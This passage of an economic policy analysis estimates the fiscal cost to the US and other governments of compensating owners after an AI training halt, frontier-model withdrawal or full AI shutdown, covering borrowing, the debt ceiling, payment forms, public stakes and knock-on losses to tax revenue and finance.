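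On 3 December, ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.06% and 30-year bonds 5.40%, according to *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (More, 2026). The 30-year yield had been as low as 4.63% in February and as high as 5.66% in October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* attributes the rise since August partly to demand for finance from a stronger economy, disrupted energy supplies and the Federal Reserve's first interest-rate increase.

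### What each bill would add

If the Treasury borrows $1 trillion, it pays $45 billion a year in interest at 4.5%, or $50.6 billion at the December yield on ten-year bonds. The table applies both rates to the central estimates of the American bills. It uses the GDP of $31.9 trillion implied by the CBO's debt figures, slightly above the rounded $31 trillion used earlier.

| Bill and scope | Sum borrowed, $ billion | Yearly interest at 4.5%, $ billion | Yearly interest at 5.06%, $ billion | Added debt, % of GDP | Debt afterwards, % of GDP |
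|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware or invested capital:** training halt | 160 | 7 | 8 | 0.5 | 101 |
| Frontier-model withdrawal | 350 | 16 | 18 | 1.1 | 102 |
| **Hardware:** full AI shutdown | 760 | 34 | 38 | 2.4 | 103 |
| **Invested capital:** full AI shutdown | 870 | 39 | 44 | 2.7 | 103 |
| **Market value:** training halt | 4,600 | 207 | 233 | 14 | 115 |
| Frontier-model withdrawal | 7,400 | 333 | 374 | 23 | 124 |
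| Full AI shutdown | 10,300 | 464 | 521 | 32 | 133 |

At the December yield, the hardware bill for a full shutdown would raise the government's interest cost by about 3%. The market-value bill would raise it by 46%, and interest would then take 31% of current revenue. Each of the three market-value bills would push the debt past its 1946 record of 106% of GDP. The CBO already expects the debt to reach 120% of GDP in 2036, and paying market value for a frontier-model withdrawal would push it above that level immediately.

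More debt also tends to make all borrowing more expensive. CBO director Phillip Swagel associates each extra percentage point of debt-to-GDP with a 0.015-point rise in long-term interest rates, according to UA.News' *CBO chief estimates US needs 5–6% real GDP growth to stabilize debt*. On that estimate, the $10.3 trillion bill would raise long-term rates by about half a point. The Treasury would pay roughly another $200 billion a year once it had refinanced its existing bonds at the higher rate. The hardware bill would add about $12 billion a year. Swagel's figure describes ordinary increases in debt, so it may understate the effect of borrowing trillions in an emergency.

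If the government paid the interest out of taxes, the $10.3 trillion debt would stay the same size while the economy grew, so it would fall from 32% of GDP to 22% by 2036 on the CBO's projections. If the government borrowed to pay the interest as well, the debt would grow by about 5% a year, faster than the economy, and reach 36% of GDP by 2036.

### How much room is left

Economists disagree about how much more the United States can safely borrow, and part of the disagreement is about which interest rate to use. The debt ratio changes each year by roughly:

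(interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + primary deficit

The CBO projects a primary deficit, which excludes interest payments, of 2.3% of GDP for 2027. Its figures imply that the government will pay an average of about 3.4% interest on its debt that year, while GDP grows by 4.4% including inflation. Because growth exceeds the interest rate, it lowers the ratio of debt to GDP by about one point, while the primary deficit raises it by 2.3 points. But the average rate is low because the Treasury sold many of its bonds when rates were lower. As it replaces them at around 5%, the average rate will catch up with growth and the one-point reduction will disappear.

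Swagel thinks the economy would need to grow by 5–6% a year after inflation to stabilise the debt if interest rates were 4–5%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group, puts the figure at 3.5–4%, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that 3% could solve the problem. With inflation at 2%, the formula roughly matches Swagel's estimate if the interest rate is 5%, and Penn Wharton's if it is 3.4%. For 3% growth to be enough, the primary deficit or interest rates would have to be lower. The economy grew at a rate of only 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

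The case for more borrowing was stronger when interest rates were low. In 2019 the economist Olivier Blanchard argued that public debt may have no fiscal cost while safe interest rates stay below the growth rate. In 2020 Jason Furman and Lawrence Summers proposed that governments keep interest payments, minus the part that compensates lenders for inflation, below 2% of GDP. By that measure, the United States now pays about 1.3%, assuming 2% inflation. The hardware bill would add less than 0.1 percentage points, while the market-value bill would add a full point and push payments over the limit. The CBO's projections imply that the country will slightly exceed the limit by 2036 even without a buyout.

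In *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, Auerbach and Gale (2026) are more worried about the long run. They project debt at 211% of GDP in 2056 if Congress extends temporary tax cuts and maintains government services, compared with the CBO's projection of 175% under current law. If interest rates were one point above the CBO's forecast, at a bit over 5%, the debt would reach 222%, according to Marketplace's *What happens to the deficit and national debt* (2026). Ten-year yields were already about that high in December. Abhi Gupta, an economist at the Budget Lab, told Marketplace that moderate but consistent deficit cuts would be enough to stabilise the debt.

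Interest rates matter more to the budget than the hardware bill does. The CBO estimates that rates 1.5 points above its February forecast would add $6 trillion to deficits through 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion* (2026). That is about eight times the hardware bill for a full shutdown.

Nobody knows at what point lenders would lose confidence. In September 2022 the British government announced unfunded tax cuts worth £45 billion a year, less than 2% of GDP, and its 30-year borrowing costs rose by more than a percentage point within days. Pension funds had to sell bonds quickly, which pushed prices down further, and the Bank of England bought some in response. A one-off hardware payment would worry lenders less than a permanent tax cut of similar size, especially if Congress passed a tax to cover the interest. Unlike Britain,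 the United States also borrows in the world's main reserve currency.

Frightened investors may lend to the US government at lower rates. Pringle names the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 as one reason long-term Treasury yields came down. A withdrawal could also lower yields at first, provided investors did not blame the government's own finances for the danger. Shai Akabas of the Bipartisan Policy Center, quoted by Reporter.gr, calls deficits of $2 trillion unsustainable, and part of his complaint is that the country is running them before any emergency has arrived.

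### Borrowing quickly

Between April and June 2020, the Treasury borrowed about $2.75 trillion from private investors, far more than the hardware bill, to pay for pandemic relief and cover lost tax revenue. The deficit for fiscal year 2020 was $3.1 trillion, or 14.7% of GDP, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025).

The Treasury normally borrows much more slowly than it did in 2020. It borrowed $742 billion between July and September 2026 and planned to borrow $800 billion in the first three months of 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Expects $618 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Borrowing, $10 Billion Below August Estimate* (2026). It would have to roughly double its borrowing for one quarter to finance the hardware bill for a full shutdown. Financing the market-value bill would take nearly eight months at the 2020 pace, even after scaling that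 pace up to today's GDP.

Central-bank purchases made the 2020 borrowing much easier. The Federal Reserve bought about $1.7 trillion of Treasury bonds between mid-March and the end of June. It paid by creating bank reserves, the deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank. Investors who sold their old bonds had cash to buy new ones, and the Fed's steady buying kept bond prices from falling.

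The Federal Reserve's bond purchases of 2020 would be harder to repeat. The Fed pays interest on the reserves it creates to buy bonds, and that rate was close to zero in 2020. In December 2026 three-month Treasury bills yielded 4.34%, and the Fed was raising rates to control inflation. Buying trillions of dollars of bonds would work against that effort, though the Fed could still buy for a few weeks to prevent a panic.

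The Treasury could also sell short-term bills, which investors buy in large amounts because they are repaid within a year. Outstanding Treasury debt is about $33 trillion, according to The Standard's *US Treasury shifts language, opening door to auction size changes*, and demand at auctions of 20- and 30-year bonds has sometimes been weak. In November the Treasury offered $25 billion of 30-year bonds, a thirtieth of the hardware cost.

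Bills have their own limit, because the Treasury must keep refinancing them at whatever rate the market demands. The Business Times' *US Treasury auction changes loom in 2027; dealers eye long-end cuts* (2026) reports a bank's forecast that bills will reach 24% of Treasury debt, above the 15–20% that the Treasury's advisers recommend. If the Treasury used bills to cover the whole hardware cost, their share would rise from 24% to 26%. If it used them to cover the market-value cost, their share would rise to 42%, and a jump in short-term rates would quickly become a budget crisis.

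### The debt ceiling and the Judgment Fund

Even if lenders are willing, the Treasury may not borrow above a ceiling set by Congress, currently $41.1 trillion. On 27 November the Treasury had $480 billion left to borrow and was using about $8 billion a day. At that pace, roughly $210 billion would be left at the end of December. The hardware bill for a training halt would fit under the ceiling, but the other American bills would not. To cover the market-value bill for a full shutdown, Congress would have to raise the ceiling by about twice the $5 trillion it added in 2025.

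The Bipartisan Policy Center estimates that, without a new law, the Treasury will probably reach the debt ceiling in February or March 2027. It could then keep paying its bills until about October through measures such as delaying payments into retirement funds (Rainey 2026, *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027*). An AI emergency in the summer of 2027 could therefore come when the government was already struggling to meet its existing commitments. Raising the ceiling early would be an inexpensive way to prepare.

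Raising the debt ceiling would not authorise the payments. The Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that provides money for a purpose. The Antideficiency Act also bars officials from promising money that Congress has not provided. A president would therefore generally need Congress to approve the money before signing buyout contracts.

Congress can act quickly, but other disputes may get in the way. In 2008 the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue, share prices fell, and the House passed an amended version four days later. In November 2026, with government funding due to expire on 11 December, four senators said they would oppose any funding deal that did not restrict the war with Iran. But politicians are willing to consider sums as large as a buyout would require. President Trump had promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if Republicans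 kept control of Congress, which would have cost over $1 trillion, more than the hardware would cost.

The Judgment Fund, which Congress created in 1956, pays final court judgments and settlements against the government without a new vote. It is a permanent appropriation with no upper limit, available when no other appropriation covers the payment. The fund paid health insurers after the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government owed them about $12 billion under a promise in the Affordable Care Act, although Congress had refused to provide the money. It has also paid nuclear power companies more than $10 billion because the government failed to collect their spent fuel.

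If officials took AI chips and a court awarded their owners $490 billion, the fund could legally pay, though the award would be about 40 times the insurers' claim. The Treasury would still have to borrow the cash under the debt ceiling. Such lawsuits are slow, so the money would probably come too late to prevent bankruptcies or win the owners' consent. A president would also need legal authority to take the chips. The Supreme Court ruled that President Truman lacked it when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

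### Ireland and China

A small country that hosts foreign data centres can face a much larger bill relative to its economy. At Lee and Greenbaum's prices, a gigawatt of new AI data centres costs about $44 billion with its chips, which is 0.14% of American GDP. In Ireland, which has many American-owned data centres, a hypothetical gigawatt would cost about an eighth of a year's national income. (This uses the roughly €320 billion that Irish statisticians reported for 2024 on a measure that strips out much of the profit of foreign companies.)

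Ireland also borrows in euros, so it cannot count on its own central bank to create money in a crisis. Most of the compensation would go to owners abroad. A host government in that position would have good reason to restrict the hardware without buying it, or to insist that an international fund pay.

China would probably find a hardware bill easier to pay. Assuming it has a tenth of the world's AI hardware, the central estimate of its bill for a full shutdown is about $110 billion, around 0.6% of its GDP. The International Monetary Fund put China's government debt at about 88% of GDP in 2024, and at well over 100% including borrowing by companies that local governments control. Yet Chinese ten-year government bonds yielded less than 2% for most of 2025. State banks hold many of them, and controls on moving money abroad leave savers with few alternatives.

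The Chinese government also owns part of the telecommunications and data-centre industry, so some of the compensation would go from one public body to another. Private owners such as Alibaba would be unlikely to win market value in court. Competing demands for money, such as local governments' debts, are more likely to limit what China could pay than a refusal by lenders.

### Ways to pay owners

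The form of payment affects how much cash a government needs at the start and who bears the risk afterwards. The table uses the American hardware bill for a full shutdown and an interest rate of 5.06%.

| Form of payment | Public cash needed in the first year, $ billion | Losses covered | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 760 | All hardware | Taxpayers, if refinancing costs rise |
| Bonds given to owners | 38 | All hardware | Owners, if bond prices fall |
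| Ten yearly instalments with interest | 99 | All hardware | Owners, if a later Congress stops paying |
| Rent for idle chips | about 160 | Chips only | Taxpayers, if the pause lasts |
| Purchase of chips only | 490 | Chips only | Owners of sites and their lenders |

**Bonds.** A government that pays owners in its own bonds does not have to find lenders. Britain did this when it nationalised its industries. The bonds would still count towards the American debt ceiling, and owners who needed cash would sell them. If interest rates rose by one percentage point straight after the bonds were issued, a ten-year bond would lose about 7% of its value. A government can also use bonds to pay less than their face value suggests. A ten-year bond with a face value of $100 that pays 3% interest is worth $84 when the market rate is 5.06%, so $760 billion of such bonds would be worth about $640 billion.

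**Instalments.** Ten equal annual payments of $76 billion would add up to the full $760 billion, but because of the delay they would be worth only about $585 billion today. To make up the difference, the government would have to pay $99 billion a year. Spreading the payments would let it withhold later ones from an owner who secretly restarted its chips or shipped them abroad. Owners would worry that a future Congress might also withhold money from those who had complied, so the law should appropriate all the payments at the start.

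**Rent for idle hardware.** A government could pay owners to keep their chips switched off. Germany similarly paid owners of lignite power plants about €1.6 billion in total to hold the plants in reserve before they closed. A two-year pause of American AI chips would cost about $315 billion, assuming $10 billion a month for depreciation and a return of perhaps 8% on the owners' $490 billion in chips. The total would pass $490 billion in the fourth year, at which point buying the chips would have cost less.

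Rent suits a pause that may end soon. It also leaves working chips with companies that want to use them, which is a drawback if the aim is to prevent a quick restart.

**Buying only the chips.** Data centres can't do AI work without their chips, so a government worried mainly about safety might leave the buildings alone. This would reduce the bill by about $270 billion, but landlords and their lenders would lose most of that amount and would probably oppose the plan. Buying only the newest chips would save little per unit of computing power, because chips bought in 2026 make up about 70% of the computing power ever sold and about 68% of the remaining value of the four largest companies' AI equipment.

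Governments could repay lenders first. Suppose a site is worth $100 million, carries a $75 million loan, and sells for $25 million after a shutdown. The owner loses its whole $25 million stake and the lender loses $50 million. A government that compensated only the lender would pay $50 million instead of the $75 million needed to compensate both, and might prevent the losses from spreading to insurers and pension funds.

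Paying only the lenders would follow the priority a bankruptcy court uses. But the lenders charged interest for taking the risk of default, and the shareholders, who are most likely to fight the withdrawal order, would get nothing. Governments could compromise by paying lenders quickly in cash and shareholders later in bonds.

**Rights that pay out if AI resumes.** A government could pay shareholders less at the start and give them a right to a further payment if it later lifts the ban. Suppose a right pays $150 billion if AI resumes in eight years and nothing otherwise. Owners who think this is 70% likely, and discount future money at 10% a year, would value the right at about $49 billion. Officials who use the same discount rate but put the chance at 20% would expect it to cost about $14 billion. This difference in their forecasts could allow the two sides to agree on a price.

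Such rights would also give owners a strong reason to push for an early restart, while a treasury that owed $150 billion on the day AI resumed would have a reason to delay it. Paying owners from the restarted industry's revenue would ease the treasury's incentive to delay. To guard against pressure from owners, an independent body could decide whether AI was safe enough to resume.

Company takeovers show how easily disputes can arise. When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought the drug company Celgene in 2019, it gave Celgene's shareholders rights to $9 a share if American regulators approved three drugs by set dates. Regulators approved one about five weeks late, so the rights paid nothing, and their holders sued Bristol-Myers, alleging that it had moved too slowly.

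### Public stakes in AI companies

Several proposals from 2026 would give the public a share of AI companies before any withdrawal. OpenAI has discussed giving the American government 5% of its shares, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage in July 2026, no other developer had said it would take part, and the deal might need an act of Congress. A 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation and would be worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation.

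In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Those payments would total about $344 billion a year, or 4.9% of the fund. If half the shares are worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion, so the bill must cover companies well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither of those two has steady profits to pay dividends from.

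The Trump administration is also interested in public stakes. Vice President JD Vance said the president prefers shares to cash payouts, and in August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in exchange for grants.

A public stake would reduce the compensation owed to private shareholders. If the government already owns a share *s* of the companies, and a withdrawal destroys *L* of their value:

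Market-value bill = (1 − *s*) × *L*

A 5% government stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would save about $155 billion in a full shutdown, only 1.5% of the $10.3 trillion American market-value bill. If the government held half of every affected American company, the bill would fall to about $5.2 trillion, but the total loss would be the same because the public fund holding the shares would lose the rest. Taxpayers would save money only if the government had acquired its shares for less than they were worth.

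OpenAI's offer would meet that condition because the company would be giving its shares away. Senator Sanders's bill might not, because if Congress took half of the shares by law, owners could claim that this was a taking and demand trillions of dollars before any withdrawal began. Congress might avoid this by designing the transfer as a tax, which the Takings Clause does not normally cover, but the owners would challenge it.

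Voting rights could matter more than the discount. A government that controlled half the votes might be able to stop a training run through the company's board, without issuing an order that could trigger compensation. Other shareholders could still sue the directors for harming the company. The dividends would also make a withdrawal less popular, because every household that received $1,000 a year from AI would have a reason to oppose it.

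In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose waiting for the companies to fail. They would turn the research teams into something like national laboratories and run the computing as a public utility, with no generous payout for executives or investors. A collapse would make the takeover cheap, because shares in a bankrupt company are worth almost nothing, but the new public owner would still have to honour, renegotiate or escape contracts such as Anthropic's computing commitments.

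By December 2026, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $3 trillion combined, so the plan's condition was far from being met. The plan also differs from a withdrawal because Schneier and Sanders want the models to keep running. A government that owned the laboratories could close them later without compensating private shareholders. But cloud companies would still own most of the chips, so the hardware bill would hardly change.

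## How the withdrawal itself would weaken public finances

The borrowing estimates assume that the US federal government keeps collecting $5.4 trillion a year. A withdrawal would reduce that income just as the compensation fell due. Share prices would fall first, within hours of a credible announcement, and shareholders would spend less. Builders would stop work on data centres, and lenders would write off some loans and lend more cautiously to other customers. Tax receipts would then fall along with sales, wages and profits, while more people claimed unemployment benefits.

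### Share prices and household spending

People tend to spend less when their shares lose value, which economists call a wealth effect. In 2021, the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek compared parts of the United States where people own many shares with parts where they own few. They estimated that each dollar of lost share wealth lowers spending by about 3.2 cents a year.

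Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), arrived at a similar rate. She calculated in 2025 that an AI bust costing American households more than $20 trillion could cut growth in consumer spending by 3.5 percentage points. At today's level of spending, that is a little under four cents for each dollar lost. In January 2026 the IMF modelled a much smaller shock, a moderate fall in AI share prices combined with tighter credit, and estimated that it would take about 0.4 percentage points off world growth.

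Most of the direct loss would fall on the rich. The top 10% of American households own 85% of shares and account for half of all consumer spending, according to a presentation published by ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. The Economist expects the fall in share prices to spare the poorest households, since they own few shares. But many of them work in shops and restaurants that would lose business when richer customers cut back.

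American spending seems to depend on share prices more than usual. It grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026). Yet The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, a commentary, reports that total wages had risen only 0.6% after inflation over the past year, and credits much of the growth to richer households spending their share gains. Households have also been saving less and drawing on their savings, according to Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*, so they have less to fall back on.

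The 3.2-cent rate may be too high for the newest AI wealth. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November, and few of their owners will have changed their spending habits yet.

### When construction stops

Estimates of AI's share of American growth vary widely. Ramzanali cites a figure of more than 90% for the first half of 2025. Apollo's *Similar Contribution to GDP Growth From Consumer Spending and Data Center Investments* (2025) found that data centres added as much to growth in those months as all consumer spending did. The Economist cited an estimate of 40% for the year to autumn 2025. PIMCO, a bond investment firm, put AI's contribution in the first half of 2025 at half a percentage point, which was nearly a third of the economy's annual growth rate of about 1.6% in that period.

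Much of the disagreement is about imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians count investment and then subtract imports. Suppose the owner of a data centre spends $60 million on imported servers and $30 million on American building work. Investment rises by $90 million, but GDP rises by only $30 million. An analyst who counts the whole $90 million will estimate AI's contribution to growth at three times the figure of one who subtracts the imports. PIMCO reports that annual imports of servers and chips had risen by $180 billion since 2023, and spending on data-centre buildings by only about $16 billion.

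The same problem affects the latest figures. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Freedom Bunker attributes a little over two percentage points of that to business investment and claims that AI drives 65% of growth. But imported AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth, according to analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ* (2026). Subtracting that from the contribution of business investment leaves a little over half a point, close to PIMCO's estimate for a year earlier. The comparison is rough because some business investment has nothing to do with AI and some of the imported equipment went into warehouses. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, estimated that AI investment added about 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

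None of these figures directly measures the effect of stopping construction. A contribution to growth measures the increase in spending, whereas a shutdown would remove all the spending. If 70% of Lee and Greenbaum's $765 billion of AI spending for 2026 takes place in the United States, and 40% of that pays for buildings and power equipment, American builders and their suppliers receive about $215 billion a year, or 0.7% of US GDP. The other 60% pays mainly for imported chips and servers, so factories in Taiwan and South Korea would lose much of that business.

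### Losses at banks, insurers and pension funds

In November 2026, the Federal Reserve examined data-centre debt closely for the first time in its regular report on financial stability. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and other private lenders hold the riskier debt.

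Most of the banks' $1 trillion in loans would probably be safe. Microsoft could repay its lenders from its other businesses, and utilities have other customers. If a fifth of the money went to borrowers that depend on AI data centres, and the banks lost 60% of that fifth, they would lose $120 billion, less than half of what American banks earn in a normal year.

Life insurers may be more fragile. The largest have unusually little capital relative to their assets, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. In a full AI shutdown, lenders could lose 47–83% of their loans on AI sites. If an insurer with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital had put a tenth of its assets into such loans, a 65% loss on them would wipe out $6.5 billion of that capital. Unlike bank depositors, though, policyholders rarely all ask for their money at once.

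Pension funds would lose money on both their shares and the private credit funds they finance. When a public pension fund loses money, the state or city behind it usually has to pay in more, so taxpayers would cover part of the loss. Workers with individual retirement accounts would bear their losses themselves. According to Ramzanali, seven in ten such accounts lost a fifth or more of their value in the dot-com crash.

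Fed governor Michael Barr worries more about forced selling than about direct losses. Hedge funds borrow money to buy shares, and when prices drop, their lenders demand more collateral. The funds then have to sell shares, which pushes prices down further. Barr warned that this could cause "self-reinforcing fire sales", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. Yicai reports that hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013.

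The selling could spread to government debt. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (2026) reports a Bank of England warning that large losses on shares might force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds. Such sales would raise the cost of borrowing for a buyout, unless enough investors bought the same bonds for safety.

Nobody knows exactly where the losses would fall. Seven large technology companies have more than $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt, according to the Fed. The Bank of England puts the debt and other commitments of the largest cloud companies above $4 trillion (Business Standard, *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*). Both totals overstate possible losses because they include future payments at face value. But the Fed thinks these companies may be much more exposed to a downturn than their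 balance sheets suggest (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*).

Some borrowers were in difficulty before any withdrawal. After share prices fell in the autumn, lenders became more reluctant to lend and companies shelved some bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may be unable to replace loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029.

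### Tax receipts at risk

Revenue from taxes on capital gains, the profit people make when they sell assets, falls much faster than other tax revenue when share prices drop. According to Treasury figures, federal revenue from these taxes fell from $127 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, and from $137 billion in 2007 to $37 billion in 2009. Capital gains taxes supply roughly a twentieth of federal revenue in a typical recent year, which would be about $270 billion now.

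California depends much more on share prices. It taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3%, and many of its highest earners receive part of their pay in shares. At the peak of the dot-com boom, capital gains and stock options provided more than a fifth of the state's general revenue. Receipts from them then fell by roughly two-thirds within two years. California must also balance its budget, so it would probably have to cut spending or raise taxes during the downturn.

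A full shutdown would eliminate almost all the tax that the federal and California governments could expect to collect on employees' shares and options at Anthropic alone. At the 3 December share price, employees' unearned share awards were worth about $130 billion, and their options would bring a profit of about $209 billion. If employees eventually paid the top federal rate of 37% on all of that, the Treasury would receive $125 billion. If they all lived in California, the state would receive $45 billion over several years, equal to about a fifth of one year's general revenue. The actual amounts would be lower, because some employees live elsewhere and tax law treats some options more generously.

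Revenue from taxes on company profits would be less at risk at first. American companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it, so PIMCO expects the biggest data-centre owners to pay little tax for the foreseeable future.

### A full shutdown worked through

The table estimates how a $10 trillion fall in the market value of American AI companies and their suppliers would affect the federal budget in the first full year. A fall of that size is about the central estimate for a full AI shutdown.

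| Step | Assumption | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss borne by Americans | Foreigners own a quarter | 7,500 |
| Household spending lost | 3.2 cents per dollar | 240 |
| Construction lost | All AI building work stops | 215 |
| GDP lost | $1.50 for each dollar of lost spending or construction | 680 |
| **Tax lost on lower GDP** | 17 cents per dollar, the current average | **115** |
| **Capital gains tax lost** | Half of $270 billion | **135** |
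| **Extra support payments** | 1.8 million more unemployed, at $20,000 each | **35** |
| **Total cost to the federal budget** | | **285** |

Each dollar of lost spending lowers GDP by more than a dollar because the people who would have earned it also spend less. The unemployment figure is based on a rule of thumb that a 2% fall in GDP raises the unemployment rate by about one percentage point.

The total would add 14% to the federal deficit of about $2 trillion. It is more than seven times the yearly interest on the $760 billion hardware bill at the December yield. If the losses continued at this rate, they would exceed the hardware bill within three years. A government that budgeted only for compensation would miss a large part of the cost, even if it paid owners nothing for their shares.

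The result depends mostly on whether the fall in share prices spreads to companies outside AI. If households lost the $20 trillion in Gopinath's estimate, they would spend $640 billion less a year, and GDP would fall by about 4% instead of 2%. A training halt would do less damage, since most chips and many building projects would still have customers.

### Would compensation soften the shock?

Supporters of a buyout could argue that compensation would interrupt this chain early. If owners and lenders got their money back, households would have less reason to cut spending, and banks and insurers less reason to stop lending. Part of the payment would return to governments as tax.

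The argument is strongest for lenders. Ramzanali describes how heavy losses could make banks and investment funds lend less to businesses unrelated to AI. A bank that holds $10 of capital for every $100 of loans may cut lending by up to $10 for each dollar it loses. If the banks in the earlier example lost $120 billion and cut lending by the full $10 for each dollar lost, they would withdraw $1.2 trillion of loans. Replacing the $120 billion of capital would prevent that. Today's banks might not need the help, because Yicai reports that their capital is close to record levels.

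Paying shareholders would support the economy much less than paying unemployed people. If shareholders spent 3.2 cents a year of each dollar they received, giving them $120 billion would raise their spending by less than $4 billion a year. Giving the same sum to unemployed people would add $84 billion within a year if they spent 70% of it. Even paying the whole hardware bill would add only about $18 billion a year to household spending, after allowing for foreign owners. These payments would not restart construction either, so the builders would still need other work.

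Full compensation would not pay for itself either. If the government covered the entire $10.3 trillion loss and thereby prevented all the losses of household spending and capital gains tax in the table, it would keep about $195 billion a year in revenue but pay about $520 billion a year in interest.

The government could recover some of the compensation through tax. Companies that have already deducted the full cost of their chips would have to count compensation for them as profit. At the 21% federal rate, up to $160 billion of the $760 billion hardware bill would return to the Treasury. The Treasury would recover less if companies had past losses to set against that profit, or if the law let them postpone the tax by buying other equipment.

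Ramzanali thinks that in a market crash, Congress should expand unemployment insurance rather than bail out AI companies, other technology companies or financial firms. If the government did help companies, he would want it to receive something in return, such as shares. Many lenders knew they were taking a risk and charged for it.

The debt on Meta's Hyperion campus gives some idea of how much risk lenders were paid to take. Meta is paying more than $5 billion in extra interest over the life of the bond. Lenders could lose $15–23 billion in a full shutdown if Meta's guarantee did not cover a government order. Ignoring the timing of the payments, the extra interest would compensate them for roughly a one-in-four chance of such a loss. It also has to cover other risks, such as the difficulty of selling the bond, so lenders were paid for some risk of a ban, but probably not for a near-certain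 one.

The objection is weaker for people who own AI shares only through an index fund or a pension, since few of them chose the risk. But they do not need the full market price to avoid hardship. A government could protect small pensions up to a limit and leave large shareholders with most of their losses.

If a government promised compensation too early, lenders would expect taxpayers to cover their losses. They would lend at lower interest rates, companies would build more, and the eventual bill would grow. The government could avoid much of this by preparing emergency loans for banks and insurers without guaranteeing the value of data-centre debt. After a withdrawal, it could lend to institutions that were sound but short of cash, and take shares in any that needed new capital.

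### Why the damage might be smaller

Some of these losses might have happened without a withdrawal. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, although prices later partly recovered, according to World Journal. Apollo's *Tail Risks Rising* puts the chance that the American economy will worsen sharply at 30%, up from 10%, and lists disappointing results from AI among the possible causes. If there were a 30% chance that a crash would have caused half of the $285 billion budget loss anyway, only about $240 billion of it would be due to the withdrawal, though the treasury would still have to cover the full amount.

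Corporate tax revenue could even rise for a year or two. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are buying about $380 billion of AI equipment in 2026. If 70% of it is in the United States, they can deduct about $265 billion from their taxable profits. Once they stopped buying, they would lose that deduction and could owe up to $55 billion more in tax a year on their other businesses.

Builders might find other work fairly quickly. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres crowded it out. The National Memo mentions widespread reports that businesses cannot find construction workers, and notes that investment in other kinds of building has been falling since the start of 2025. It also reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, after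 falling for decades before the AI boom. A withdrawal would free electricians to work on housing and factories, and memory chips for use in ordinary computers.

The withdrawal would also free savings for the government to borrow. The largest cloud companies expect to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. If they stopped, investors would have to put that money elsewhere, and it would be enough to buy 40% of the bonds needed to pay for the hardware.

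Lower interest rates could help the budget more than anything else on this list. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world. The National Memo describes a common view that this investment explains most of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in ten-year Treasury yields, but its commentator is not convinced and thinks investors may expect higher rates from the Fed. The CBO estimates that rates 1.5 points higher would add $6 trillion to deficits through 2036, which implies that a one-point fall would save roughly $4 trillion and a quarter-point fall about $1 trillion.

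The Fed could also help by cutting interest rates. It held its main rate at 3.75–4% in October, and Reuters reports that the economy was growing well above the roughly 2% that some officials think it can sustain without adding to inflation. A fall in demand would ease the pressure on prices and allow the Fed to cut. It could lower the rate by more than twice the 1.5 percentage points it cut in March 2020, which brought the rate close to zero.

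Most of these gains would come later than the losses. Share prices can fall and contractors can send workers home within a day, but a housing developer needs land, permits and buyers before hiring those workers. The Treasury would save on interest only as it replaced older bonds. Governments could shorten the gap by preparing building projects in advance and paying unemployment benefits promptly, which would cost far less than covering shareholders' losses.
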